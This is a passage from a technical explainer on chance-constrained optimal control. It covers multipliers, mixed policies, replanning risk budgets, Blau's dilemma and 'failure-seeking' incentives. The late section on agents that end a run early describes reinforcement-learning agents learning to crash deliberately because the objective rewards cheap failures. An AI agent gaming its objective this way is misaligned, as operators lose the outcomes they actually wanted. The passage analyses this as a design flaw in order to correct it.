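2. Compute the cheapest policy, ignoring safety except to choose between equally cheap actions. If it is safe in at least a share $\alpha$ of runs, use it, because the constraint costs nothing.
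3. Otherwise, set a lower limit of 0 for $\lambda$ and an upper limit of
$$\lambda_{\text{high}}=\frac{C_{\text{safest}}-C_{\text{cheapest}}}{V_{\text{safest}}-\alpha},$$
where $C$ is the expected cost of a policy and $V$ its probability of a safe run.
4. Run the recursion with $\lambda$ halfway between the limits and compute the safety of the resulting policy. If it is $\alpha$ or less, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit. If it is more, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit. Repeat until the remaining error is small enough.
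5. Mix the policies found at the two limits so that the overall safety is exactly $\alpha$.

At the upper limit in step 3, $\lambda_{\text{high}}$, no policy with a probability of safety below $\alpha$ can be optimal. Replacing such a policy with the safest one raises that probability by more than $V_{\text{safest}}-\alpha$ and adds at most $C_{\text{safest}}-C_{\text{cheapest}}$ to the cost, so the replacement always improves the score when $\lambda=\lambda_{\text{high}}$. The formula requires $V_{\text{safest}}>\alpha$. If $V_{\text{safest}}=\alpha$, the designer can use a very large $\lambda$ instead.

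The halving in step 4, called *bisection*, works because a higher price never makes the optimal policy less safe. To show the whole procedure, the next example adds two routes to the short route and the detour from the earlier invented example, and again requires 60% safety.

| Route | Expected cost | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 50% |
| Short route at low speed | 11.5 | 62% |
| Middle route | 12 | 75% |
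| Detour | 16 | 90% |

The detour is safe enough and the short route isn't, so the first two steps don't solve the problem. The upper limit on $\lambda$ is $(16-10)/(0.9-0.6)=20$. Each route's score is its expected cost minus $\lambda$ times its probability of safety. At $\lambda=20$, the middle route has the lowest score, $-3$. At the midpoint, 10, its score is still the lowest, at 4.5 against 5 for the short route, so the upper limit falls to 10. At 5, the short route has the lowest score, at 7.5 against 8.25 for the middle route, so the lower limit rises to 5.

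From here on, the limits close in on 8, where the two routes score the same, but the policies at the limits no longer change. The probability of drawing the safer one is

$$p=\frac{\alpha-V_{\text{low}}}{V_{\text{high}}-V_{\text{low}}}=\frac{0.6-0.5}{0.75-0.5}=0.4.$$

The robot takes the middle route in 40% of runs and the short route in 60%. It completes exactly 60% of runs safely, at an expected cost of 10.8.

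After $M$ halvings, the mixed policy's cost exceeds the optimum by at most $\tfrac14\cdot 2^{-M}\cdot\lambda_{\text{high}}$. If $\lambda_{\text{high}}$ starts at 20, ten halvings bring this bound below 0.005. In one vehicle simulation, Schmid and colleagues reached a tolerance of one millionth after 20 iterations.

### Why two policies are enough

Every deterministic policy has an expected cost and a probability of safety, which together make a point on a chart. A mixed policy draws at random between deterministic policies, so its point is a weighted average of theirs. The points of all mixed policies fill the *convex hull* of the deterministic ones, which is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. The lowest-cost point with a given safety lies on an edge of this shape. Each edge is a straight line between two corners, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy,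 so a draw between two policies is always enough. The optimal $\lambda$ is the slope of that edge.

In the example, the edge runs from the short route to the middle route. The slow version of the short route lies above this edge because it costs 11.5, while a mixture of the short and middle routes that is also 62% safe costs 10.96. No value of $\lambda$ therefore makes the slow version optimal, even though it is the lowest-cost single route that meets the requirement. A designer who rules out random draws and takes the policy at the upper limit of $\lambda$ would get the middle route, at a cost of 12, and miss the slow version.

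Ono and colleagues found a gap of this kind in a 2015 simulation of a Mars landing, where the cost was the distance a rover would have to drive to its science targets. With a failure allowance of 1%, the best plan aimed near one target, and the expected drive was about 638 metres. With an allowance of 0.1%, the aim jumped to another target with fewer obstacles around it, and the expected drive grew to about 645 metres. The computed risk was only 0.016%, because no value of $\lambda$ produced a policy with a risk of 0.1%. Mixing the plans on either side of the jump would have used the rest of the allowance and slightly shortened the expected drive.

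Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, prove that a random draw can lower the cost by at most the *duality gap*, the difference between the best cost without a draw and the highest lower bound on the cost that any price gives. In the route example, the gap is $11.5-10.8=0.7$. They also show that a problem with $K$ constraints needs a draw between at most $K+1$ policies. A designer who limits both the risk of a collision and the risk of a late delivery may therefore need to draw between three policies.

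Randomising can help a delivery robot even though it faces wind rather than an opponent who tries to predict its moves, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ono and colleagues explain that the benefit comes from the constraint, which conflicts with the objective as if two players shared one controller.

The chance of a safe delivery is 60% before the draw but either 50% or 75% afterwards, so no run has the specified safety once its policy is drawn. The controller must keep to that policy until the run ends. An operator who redraws whenever the safer route comes up will always end up with the short route and a 50% chance of a safe delivery. Over thousands of deliveries, the mixture achieves the specified 60% on average, but after a single expensive mission it would be hard to explain to the customer that a random draw had selected the riskier plan.

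This matters more when the two policies are further apart. In a simulated task of reaching a target with a probability of 60%, Schmid and colleagues mixed a policy with a cost of 10.69 and a success rate of 52.8% with one that had a cost of 14.82 and a success rate of 68.8%. The mixture had a cost of 12.56, so an operator who refused the draw and always used the safer policy would incur an 18% higher cost. In a task of staying inside a safe set with a probability of 90%, the two policies were safe in 89.98% and 90.01% of runs and their costs differed by 0.01, so the draw made practically no difference.

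### Charging for every unsafe step

Before the binary state, Ono and colleagues made dynamic programming work by replacing the constraint with a stricter one. *Boole's inequality* states that the probability of at least one violation is no greater than the sum of the probabilities at the individual steps:

$$P(\text{unsafe run})\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{N}P(x_k\notin\mathcal{S}).$$

The sum on the right is the expected number of unsafe steps. If it stays within the failure allowance, so does the probability of an unsafe run. Because the sum has a separate term for each step, the computer doesn't have to track earlier steps. It adds $\lambda$ to the cost of every step outside the safe set and runs the ordinary recursion.

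The approximation is good when failures are rare and brief. Ono and colleagues set allowances of 10%, 1% and 0.1% on a map with random obstacles. In 10,000 simulated runs at each allowance, the failure rates were 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06%. Part of the unused allowance came from the lack of a random draw, as in the Mars example, and the rest came from Boole's inequality.

It becomes poor when runs that leave the safe set stay outside it, as the collapsed fish stock does. If unsafe runs typically spend 15 steps outside, an allowance of 40% permits only about 2.7% of runs to fail.

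The vehicle in the restricted-area experiment is a *unicycle*, a simple model in which the controller chooses only the heading. Random pushes shift it by about 2.2 units in each direction per step, almost as far as the 3 units it travels. Schmid and colleagues tuned both controllers to the same safety of 90%, so the difference in average cost, 7,260 against 7,580, came only from penalizing entry into the area once or repeatedly, not from an overcautious constraint. With the binary state, $b_k$ switches to 0 when the vehicle crosses the border, and the penalty no longer influences the heading after that.

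In a second layout, the unsafe area is in the middle of the map, where costs are lowest. Staying in the unsafe area then lowers the cost of an unsafe run, which makes the error from Boole's inequality much larger. At a required safety of 60%, the full method of Ono and colleagues had a cost of 5,822, and the method with the binary state had a cost of 4,122, or 29% less. At a required safety of 10%, the costs were 4,113 and 1,522, respectively.

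For the 10% case, Schmid and colleagues also separated two sources of loss. When they kept the repeated charge but calculated each policy's true safety, the cost fell from 4,113 to 3,330. That reduction was the loss from overestimating the risk. The remaining difference, from 3,330 to 1,522, came from the repeated charge itself, which steers the search towards the wrong policies.

Raising $\lambda$ does not always fix this. Schmid and colleagues describe a three-step task with two policies that perform equally well apart from safety. One fails with probability 0.1 at the first step and stays unsafe for all three steps. The other fails with probability 0.2, but only at the last step. Because the penalty applies at every unsafe step, the expected penalty is $0.3\lambda$ for the first policy and $0.2\lambda$ for the second. The method therefore picks the policy that fails twice as often, for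 any positive $\lambda$.

Penalizing a violation repeatedly makes the actual safety level differ from the required one by an amount that depends on how long failures last. A designer who wants to discourage long violations should therefore limit their duration explicitly.

### Linear programs and continuous time

Schmid and colleagues showed in 2024 how to find $\lambda$ without bisection by solving a *linear program*, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Its unknowns are $\lambda$ and all the values $J_k(x,b)$. The program maximises the value at the starting state, while keeping each value no greater than the cost of any available action plus the expected value at the next step. This yields the optimal $\lambda$, but can leave the values of other states too low to derive a policy from them. A second program therefore fixes $\lambda$ and raises all the values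 together. The last step is again to mix two policies that are optimal for that $\lambda$, the one with the lowest cost and the safest one.

On a coarse grid with 121 positions and 12 actions, the calculation took between one and two minutes. The policies met the required safety exactly on the grid, but a vehicle's real state is continuous. In 10,000 simulated runs without the grid, safety was 86.0% instead of 90%, 57.1% instead of 60%, and 30.8% instead of 35%. A designer using such a grid should check the policy on a finer simulation and, if necessary, recompute it with a higher $\alpha$.

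Linear programs also become unwieldy as the model grows. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the number of inequalities is a burden even for small models. For tasks with no end point, where later costs count for less, they alternate between solving the problem without the extra constraints and moving the result to the nearest point that satisfies them. If no policy meets the constraints, their algorithm detects this and finds a policy that violates them as little as possible.

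In continuous time, Patil and colleagues avoid both Boole's inequality and the binary state. They stop the calculation at the *exit time*, when the system first leaves the safe set or the task ends. A run that stops on the boundary of the safe set has failed, so the final position shows whether the run was safe. They then raise $\lambda$ if the failure probability is above the allowance, lower $\lambda$ if the probability is below it, and repeat.

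They prove *strong duality*, which means that the best penalty on failure yields an optimal policy for the original constrained problem. The proof requires random disturbances to act through the same channels as the controls, and control effort to be penalized less in directions with more noise. These conditions also let them estimate the policy from simulated runs of the uncontrolled system instead of on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. They tested the method on a car model with five state variables.

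The proof also assumes that the failure probability changes continuously with $\lambda$. This continuity makes a random draw unnecessary. Patil and colleagues expect it to hold under mild conditions but leave the analysis for later. The assumption would have failed in the Mars example, where the risk jumped past the allowance.

Infinite-horizon tasks are even harder. According to *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026), computing policies for their joint chance constraints without conservative approximations remains an open problem.

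### Planning again during the mission

The heating controllers described earlier use model predictive control, which computes a new plan at every step instead of a complete policy in advance. A joint chance constraint covers the whole mission, but each plan covers only part of it, so the designer has to decide how much risk to allow in each plan.

Suppose a mission has 50 steps and a failure allowance of 1%, and the controller plans ten steps ahead. Giving each plan a proportional share of 0.2% may not keep the mission within its allowance, because a plan can use its whole share on the first step. The controller carries out that step, makes a new plan with a fresh 0.2%, and can do the same again. After 50 steps, the risks may add up to 10%. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) proves that the total can exceed the allowance by a factor equal to the number of steps in each plan, and proposes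 a risk budget for the whole mission instead.

Requiring a safety of $\alpha$ from every new plan doesn't work either, even if each plan extends to the end of the mission. After bad luck, there may be no plan that still reaches $\alpha$, so the controller has no solution. The rule also allows too much risk after good luck. With $\alpha=0.6$, a robot one step from its customer and almost certain to succeed could take a new 40% risk to save some battery.

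Wang and Gros solved this in 2021 by comparing each new plan with the previous one. From the present state $x_k$, the new plan must satisfy

$$P(\text{rest of run safe}\mid x_k,\text{new plan})\;\ge\;\gamma_k\,P(\text{rest of run safe}\mid x_k,\text{old plan}),$$

where the designer chooses each $\gamma_k$ between 0 and 1. If the first plan has a safety of $S_0$, the whole mission is safe with a probability of at least $S_0\,\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_{N-1}$. The designer sets this product equal to $\alpha$.

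When every $\gamma_k$ equals 1, a robot whose chance of success has fallen to 30% needs a new plan that is at least 30% safe, and a robot whose chance is 99.9% needs one that is at least 99.9% safe. A solution always exists because the controller can continue with the old plan. Values of $\gamma_k$ below 1 let the controller trade some safety for a lower cost. If the first plan is 92% safe and the mission requires 90%, each of the 49 later plans in a 50-step mission may give up about 0.045% of the remaining probability of success.

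The guarantee depends on plans that extend to the end of the mission. Wang and Gros left shorter plans for future work. A controller that looks only ten steps ahead would need to estimate the risk in all later steps.

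## Working out when a cheaper unsafe option is preferred

An optimal controller steers into failure if doing so lowers the control objective by more than $\lambda$ times the resulting drop in the probability of staying safe. A designer can check this by hand in a small problem, and the same comparison determines what the solver does in larger ones.

### Splitting the expected cost

Let $V$ be the probability of a safe run, $C_s$ the average cost of safe runs and $C_u$ the average cost of unsafe ones. In these symbols, the earlier split of the expected cost reads

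$$C = V\,C_s + (1-V)\,C_u .$$

With $C_s$ and $C_u$ fixed, each additional percentage point of failures changes the expected cost $C$ by $0.01\,(C_u-C_s)$, so more failures lower it exactly when $C_u$ is below $C_s$. If a successful delivery uses 20 units of battery and a failed one uses 5, each extra point saves an average of 0.15 units per run. If a failed run instead uses 30 units because the robot wanders until time runs out, each extra point adds an average of 0.1 units per run, and there is no incentive to fail.

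A new policy usually changes all of these quantities. If its values are $V'$, $C_s'$ and $C_u'$, the expected cost changes by

$$C'-C = V'(C_s'-C_s) + (1-V')(C_u'-C_u) - (V-V')(C_s-C_u).$$

A policy can lower the expected cost by reducing the cost of safe runs, reducing the cost of failed runs, or failing more often. Someone who asks for a robot that saves battery presumably wants it to use less battery on completed deliveries, but the standard problem gives the same credit for a unit saved in any of these ways. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) calls the resulting preference for low-cost failures a "failure-seeking bias". From here on, an objective has a *failure-seeking incentive* if a policy can score better by failing more often or at lower cost.

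The multiplier sets the exchange rate. At price $\lambda$, a less safe policy B beats a safer policy A if

$$C_A - C_B > \lambda\,(V_A - V_B),$$

that is, if its saving exceeds $\lambda$ times the safety lost. Schmid and colleagues used this comparison in both directions in a 2023 proof. A policy can be optimal at price $\lambda$ only if every less safe policy saves at most $\lambda$ per unit of safety lost, and every safer policy costs at least $\lambda$ per unit gained. In the earlier example with four routes, the middle route passes this test at any price between 8 and about 26.7. Below 8 the short route wins, and above 26.7 the detour does.

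A similar test applies partway through a run. If giving up has zero cost, the controller continues only while the expected remaining cost is below $\lambda$ times the remaining chance of success, regardless of the cost already incurred. At $\lambda=20$, a robot that needs 12 more units of battery and has a 50% chance of arriving gives up, because 12 is more than $20 \times 0.5 = 10$.

### Going or staying

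In the simplest case, with invented numbers, a robot has two options. It can attempt a delivery, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and uses 20 units of battery whether or not it succeeds, or it can stay at the start, which uses no battery and always fails. The required probability of success is $\alpha=0.6$.

Staying every time breaks the requirement, but going every time is safer than necessary, so the optimum is a mixed policy that goes with probability $0.6/0.9=2/3$, at an expected cost of 13.33. Over 90 runs, the robot sets out 60 times, delivers 54 parcels and fails 6 times through bad luck. In the other 30 runs it never moves, so 30 of the 36 failures are deliberate.

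On average, the robot uses a third less battery than one that always sets out, but only because it attempts fewer deliveries. Each successful delivery still uses 20 units. Total battery use per parcel delivered is 22.2 units for both robots, so the operator gets no more deliveries out of a battery.

The multiplier is also 22.2. Going scores $20-0.9\lambda$ and staying scores 0, so the two are equal at $\lambda=20/0.9$. The robot always stays if $\lambda$ is lower and always goes if it is higher. The multiplier equals the battery use per parcel because the robot can only get more successful runs here by setting out more often.

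Forbidding the random draw would make this robot go every time, but it isn't a dependable fix in longer tasks, because the disturbance can replace the draw. A robot could stand still for one step, let a random push move it, and set out only if the push was towards the customer. It would then still skip some deliveries without using a random draw.

Schmid and colleagues published an even smaller case in 2026. The controller makes a single decision and must be safe with probability at least $\alpha=0.25$. One action costs nothing and is always unsafe, and the other costs 1 and is safe half the time. The only optimal policy picks each with probability one half. Half of all runs then fail because the controller picks the free action, and another quarter fail even though it picks the costly one. Always picking the costly action would double the share of safe runs, and each safe run would still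 cost 1. In their larger delivery-robot simulations, loosening the safety requirement likewise changed how often the robot set out but not the cost of a successful delivery.

A robot with more than one route doesn't always give up deliveries. Suppose it also has a shortcut that uses 14 units and succeeds with probability 0.7. That is 20 units per parcel delivered, compared with 22.2 for the original route. At $\alpha=0.8$, the optimal policy is to take each route half the time and never stay at the start, so every failure is a failed attempt. This uses 17 units on average. At $\alpha=0.6$, the robot takes the shortcut in six runs out of seven and stays at the start in the seventh, using 12 units on average.

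If staying is free and always fails, using a route less often reduces its average cost and its success rate in the same proportion, so the cost per delivered parcel stays the same. The lowest-cost way to reach a low success rate is therefore to take the route with the lowest cost per delivered parcel and skip some runs. The controller deliberately skips runs whenever $\alpha$ is below that route's success probability, which the designer can check before solving the control problem.

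### A certain route that loses to a risky one

In the go-or-stay example, failing leaves the cost of a successful delivery unchanged. Roche and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which the preferred policy also has a higher cost when it succeeds. At the start, a planner can choose a safe route of four steps, each costing 5, which always reaches the goal at a total cost of 20. The alternative is a gamble whose first step also costs 5. With probability 0.4 it leads to a longer route that reaches the goal at a total cost of 25, and with probability 0.6 it leads to a dead end.

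The failed run has cost only 5 by then. Roche and colleagues add a penalty of 10 for the dead end, which brings it to 15. The expected cost of the gamble is

$$0.4\times 25+0.6\times 15=19,$$

which is less than 20. A planner that minimises expected cost therefore prefers a route that fails more often than not and costs more when it succeeds. Compared with the safe route, 40% of runs cost 5 more and 60% cost 5 less. The failures are cheap because they happen early. This planner even pays a penalty for failing, though one too small to reverse the ranking.

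With a requirement of $\alpha=0.7$, the controller can gamble half the time but not every time. The optimal policy takes each route with probability 0.5, which gives a success rate of $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.4=0.7$ and an expected cost of 19.5. The multiplier is $1/0.6$, or about 1.67, so the controller gives up certain arrival for only a small reduction in expected cost.

| Policy | Successful runs | Average cost of all runs | Average cost of successful runs | Total cost per successful run |
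|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gamble | 40% | 19 | 25 | 47.5 |
| Equal mixture | 70% | 19.5 | 21.4 | 27.9 |

The mixture is better than the safe route only in the average cost of all runs, the column that the standard problem minimises. Roche and colleagues conclude that a chance constraint limits the bias but does not remove it, because the objective still rewards failure.

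They also found signs of this in larger problems. In one, a vehicle crosses a triangular grid with 25 rows and may get a flat tyre after each move. A flat tyre with no spare at hand is a dead end. The planner minimised the average cost of all runs, including a penalty for dead ends, subject to a required success rate. As that rate changed, the planner kept roughly the same strategy and altered only the share of runs that succeeded. At a required rate of 2%, its successful runs cost 39.8 on average, although another policy with the same success rate reached the goal for 28.4. A requirement this loose should leave plenty of room for quick, risky routes, but nothing in the planner's objective particularly favoured them.

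### What a stricter requirement changes

Most real requirements are far stricter than 60% or 70%. If a task can always succeed at an average cost of $C_s$, and a deliberate failure costs $C_u$, failing in a share $1-\alpha$ of runs saves

$$(1-\alpha)(C_s-C_u)$$

per run. For a perfectly reliable robot that uses 20 units per delivery and nothing when it stays, the saving is 8 units at $\alpha=0.6$, 0.2 at 99% and 0.002 at 99.99%. An operator would never notice the last of these in a battery log.

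The optimal robot still uses the whole allowance. At 99.99% and a million deliveries a year, it leaves 100 parcels at the start on purpose, which saves 2,000 units out of 20 million. Each deliberate failure saves the same 20 units as before, so the multiplier is 20 at each of these levels. The same happens in the counterexample of Roche and colleagues. With a 99% requirement, the planner gambles in one run out of 60, and the expected cost falls from 20 to 19.98. Raising $\alpha$ limits how often the controller can choose the unsafe option, but doesn't reduce the saving from each failure.

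If some failures are unavoidable, they use up part of the allowed failure probability $1-\alpha$ and leave less for deliberate ones. The robot in the go-or-stay example succeeds in at most 90% of runs. With a requirement of 89%, it stays at the start in only one run out of 90, and with 90% it never does. Setting $\alpha$ to the highest achievable value would prevent deliberate failure, but it would also force the controller to accept any increase in control cost to gain the last fraction of safety.

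The last few percentage points of safety can add greatly to a policy's cost. Schmid and colleagues (2024) simulated a vehicle that had to stay inside a safe set. The safest policy kept 96.44% of runs safe at a cost of 11.43. The optimal policy for a 90% requirement kept exactly 90% of runs safe at a cost of 2.17, which is 81% lower. Few operators would object to that trade if an unsafe run only means that the vehicle strays outside a marked area.

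A fully used allowance doesn't prove that the controller fails on purpose. It may have used the allowance on a risky shortcut, as the robot with two routes did at $\alpha=0.8$. In the same paper's task of reaching a target, the lowest-cost policy used no speed, so failing had no cost. It reached the target in fewer than 0.5% of runs, and only because of random pushes. The safest policy succeeded in 87.41% of runs at a cost of 23.51, while the mixture that met the 60% requirement had a cost of 12.56. Cost per success was 26.9 for the safest policy and 20.9 for the mixture.

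If the vehicle had only followed the safest policy less often, that figure would have stayed at 26.9. It must have done something else, perhaps driving more economically or giving up on safety after an unlucky push. The designer needs separate average costs for safe and unsafe runs to find out which.

A controller may also appear to give up because no policy can satisfy its specification. Grontas and colleagues limited both collisions and path length for an agent crossing a grid with 45 obstacles. When they made the two limits incompatible, the computed policy seemed to choose at random between a route with too high a risk of collision and wandering in an open part of the grid. This resembles the go-or-stay robot, but wandering did not lower the penalty, which was the same for every step spent away from the destination. The wandering was part of a compromise between two limits that no policy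 could meet together. It therefore helps to check that the specification is achievable before blaming the incentive.

### When the trade is sensible

One fair defence of a controller that plans trajectories that sometimes fail is that it does exactly what the designer asked, which was to minimise average cost over all runs while keeping the share of failures within a set limit. If allowing more failures within that limit would lower the average cost, a solver that didn't allow them would return the wrong answer.

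In some systems, the optimal solution is also the one the operator wants. For example, a battery-powered weather station might have to transmit a reading in at least 90% of hours. If all readings are equally useful and the software can fill short gaps, skipping a transmission harms nobody and extends the battery's life, so the station should skip one hour in ten. Here $1-\alpha$ is a quota, and the operator could reasonably object if the station transmitted every hour.

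The delivery robot's operator probably meant 60% as the worst performance they could tolerate in bad conditions, which is how people tend to choose $\alpha$. The standard problem allows that performance in any conditions. The multiplier helps to detect this mismatch. In the go-or-stay example it is 22.2, so the robot gives up a delivery to save about 22 units of battery. If a missed delivery costs the operator the equivalent of 100 units in refunds and lost custom, giving it up loses more than it saves, and either the requirement or the objective needs to change.

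The failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Schmid and colleagues observed in 2023 that when all safe actions have high costs, the optimal policy may favour actions that are likely to violate the constraint. If a robot can see the weather before it sets out, it will concentrate its deliberate failures on stormy days, when a delivery uses the most battery. That saves battery when parcels can wait, but it would be a poor way to deliver medicine to people who are snowed in.

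### Blau's dilemma

A forecast lets a planner choose which cases to fail in, so it matters how a chance constraint treats information. Operations researchers argued about this in the 1970s and 1980s. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* defines the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) as the expected gain in profit from knowing uncertain outcomes at planning time, which is the most a planner should pay for any survey or forecast. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the corresponding gain from an imperfect source. Neither should be negative, since a planner can always ignore the information. Plummer (1985), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information*, calls it "well accepted" that accurate information has a non-negative value.

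Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which the basic chance-constrained model leads to

$$0 > \text{EVSI} > \text{EVPI}.$$

Information makes the planner worse off, and perfect information does more damage than partial information.

An invented heating oil problem gives the same ordering. Nine winters in ten are mild, with a demand of 100 units, and one in ten is harsh, with a demand of 150. A company must meet demand with a probability of at least 90%, and each unit costs 1 to produce. The company chooses one production level for each forecast and does not randomize. With no forecast, it produces 100 units every year and runs short in harsh winters, which the requirement allows.

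Suppose the company now receives a perfect forecast, and the requirement applies to the probability of meeting demand given that forecast. Before a harsh winter, 100 units would meet demand with probability zero, so the company has to produce 150. Its average cost rises to $0.9\times100+0.1\times150=105$, so the value of perfect information is $-5$. If instead a warning comes before half of the harsh winters and never before a mild one, the company produces 150 units in 5% of years and 100 in the rest. Its average cost is then 102.5, so the value of this partial information is $-2.5$.

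The negative values disappear if the requirement covers all winters together:

| Average production cost | No forecast | Warning before half of harsh winters | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement applies after each forecast | 100 | 102.5 | 105 |
| Requirement applies to all winters together | 100 | 95 | 90 |

Information now saves money, but only because the company produces nothing when it expects a harsh winter. The chance constraint allows a shortage in one year out of ten, and a shortage of 150 units counts the same as one of 50. With a perfect forecast, customers in a harsh winter get no oil, whereas they got two thirds of what they needed without one.

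The joint chance constraint in the standard problem covers all runs together, so a controller that solves it never does worse with more observations. But it can use those observations to identify the runs in which failure saves the most. Applying the requirement after each forecast protects customers in a harsh winter, and the extra 5 units pay for oil they receive. The "negative value" arises because the model's objective includes this expense but not the benefit of preventing shortages.

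In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Charnes and Cooper (1975) defend their method against Blau. They divide the dilemma into two parts: perfect information is worth less than sample information, and both have negative value. They also complain that Blau only hints at his philosophical objections about Bayesian and classical statistics. That may be a fair criticism of his wider argument, but it does not address the inequality.

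*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* goes further in its criticism. It compares the method with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner pays for corrective action once the outcome is known, and argues that the two can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent. It calls chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". This seems too harsh for cases like the weather station, where the operator cares about the share of failures, but it is reasonable for the oil company, whose customers care how large the shortage is.

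In 1985, Jagannathan tried to remove the anomaly by giving the planner a utility function, which scores every outcome on a single scale. Information then never has negative value. *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* objects that the new problem is not equivalent to the original, so this result doesn't refute Blau's example. The objection looks right, because a utility function specifies how bad a failure is, which the chance constraint leaves out. Nau (1987) revisited the exchange in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

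### Agents that end a run early

The same incentive arises in reinforcement learning when every step adds to the cost and a failure ends the run. Roche and colleagues give the example of a firefighting drone that crashes after ten seconds in the air. If a successful flight takes two minutes and the objective is to minimize average flight time, each crash counts as 10 seconds instead of 120, which lowers the average even though the drone has achieved nothing.

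A reward for success has to be large enough to outweigh the cost of the extra steps an attempt takes. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 1 per step, needs 20 steps for an attempt and succeeds with probability 0.9. It can also drive straight into an obstacle, which ends the run after one step. With a success reward of 15, an attempt has an expected net cost of $20-0.9\times15=6.5$, while the crash costs 1. Crashing at once is therefore the better choice, as it is for any success reward below about 21.1.

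An agent can also learn to crash when the reward is large enough to make reaching the goal the better choice. Early in training it rarely reaches the goal, so it has received the penalty for driving many times and the reward hardly ever. From that experience, ending the run by crashing looks like the option with the lowest penalty. In their 2026 experiments with learning agents, Schmid and colleagues gave the reward only at the end of a run that had reached the target, and they note that such scarce reward can make learning slow or even unstable.

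Schmid and colleagues (2023) compare deliberate constraint violations with reports of short-sighted learning agents that take quick rewards and damage their long-term performance. Those agents stop doing this after enough training, once they have found the optimal policy. More training may not remove violations in the standard problem, because the optimal policy may itself violate the constraint. With a reward of 15, for example, more training would make the agent crash more reliably.

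## Penalising failure or putting safety first

If an agent crashes because crashing lowers its expected cost, a large enough penalty for failure will make it stop. The oldest remedy is therefore to add a fixed penalty, $D$, to the cost of every failed run. A reward for success has the same effect. Replacing a reward of 15 per success with a penalty of 15 per failure adds 15 to every policy's expected cost, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In the crash example, an attempt becomes the better choice only when the penalty exceeds about 21.1.

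A designer can raise the failure penalty $D$ gradually, and making it infinite gives a safety-first rule. No reduction in cost then justifies even a slightly higher risk of failure, and cost only decides between equally safe policies.

### Adding a charge to a chance constraint

Suppose the controller already has a chance constraint and the designer adds the charge on top. With $C$ for the expected cost and $V$ for the probability of a safe run, the problem is to minimise

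$$C + D(1-V)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V\ge\alpha.$$

Let $\mu$ be the multiplier of the constraint in this new problem. The priced objective is

$$C + D(1-V)+\mu(\alpha-V)\;=\;C-(D+\mu)V+(D+\mu\alpha).$$

The last bracket is the same for every policy, so the optimal policy depends only on the sum $D+\mu$. In the standard problem, the price at which the controller uses exactly its allowance is $\lambda$. That price is still $\lambda$ here, but the charge now supplies part of it:

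$$\mu=\begin{cases}\lambda-D & \text{if } D\le\lambda,\\ 0 & \text{if } D>\lambda.\end{cases}$$

A failure penalty $D$ below $\lambda$ does not change the optimal policy. When the constraint binds, the competing policies all fail in a share $1-\alpha$ of runs, so they all incur the same expected penalty, $D(1-\alpha)$, and their ranking stays the same.

The counterexample by Roche and colleagues, in which a gamble competes with a safe route, shows the effect in numbers. The safe route costs 20. The gamble costs 13 plus $0.6D$, because it fails in 60% of runs. With a required success rate of 70%, the results are:

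| Charge $D$ | Expected cost of the gamble, with charge | Multiplier $\mu$ | Best policy with the requirement | Best policy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 11.67 | Each route half the time | Always gamble |
| 10 | 19 | 1.67 | Each route half the time | Always gamble |
| 11.67 | 20 | 0 | Any mixture with at least 70% success | Any mixture |
| 15 | 22 | 0 | Always the safe route | Always the safe route |

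Roche and colleagues' penalty of 10 lowers the multiplier by 86%, yet the planner still gambles in half of all runs. The penalty is only 1.67 too small, but a designer who tried it might conclude that penalties don't work.

Once the charge $D$ exceeds $\lambda$, the constraint is slack and the charge alone determines the policy. In the earlier example with four delivery routes and a 60% requirement, $\lambda$ is 8. With a charge of 10, the robot always takes the middle route, which is safe in 75% of runs. With a charge above about 26.7, it always takes the detour, which is safe in 90%. Safety therefore rises in jumps as the charge increases, and no charge makes an intermediate level the only optimal one.

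This suggests using both tools together. The designer sets $D$ to an honest estimate of the loss from a failure and $\alpha$ to the lowest acceptable success rate. If $\mu$ is still positive, the requirement is stricter than the estimated loss would justify. For the robot that can go or stay, $\lambda$ was 22.2, so a penalty of 100 makes it always set out. If the operator loses only 5 units from a missed delivery, the robot keeps skipping a third of its runs, and $\mu$ is 17.2. Skipping those runs is consistent with the operator's own figures, because they imply that a delivery isn't worth the battery it uses.

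A fixed penalty for failure doesn't affect the choice between policies that fail equally often. Suppose two delivery policies both succeed in 90% of runs. Policy A uses 20 units of battery in every run. Policy B uses 21 units when it succeeds and 5 when it fails, which is 19.4 on average. A penalty of $D$ per failure adds $0.1D$ to both averages, so B has the lower total for any value of $D$, even though it uses more battery on each successful delivery. The penalty can stop a controller from failing more often, but the controller can still lower its total by using less battery in the runs that fail.

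### How large the charge must be

If some policy never fails, a large enough penalty for failure makes every optimal policy safe. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large the penalty must be for a learning agent that collects a reward between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ at every step. A reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives a penalty $d$ at every step from then on.

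The agent must also avoid states that are not yet unsafe but inevitably lead to unsafe ones, such as when a car is moving too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. Thomas and colleagues assume that such a state leads to a violation within $H$ steps whatever the agent does, and that actions have no random effects.

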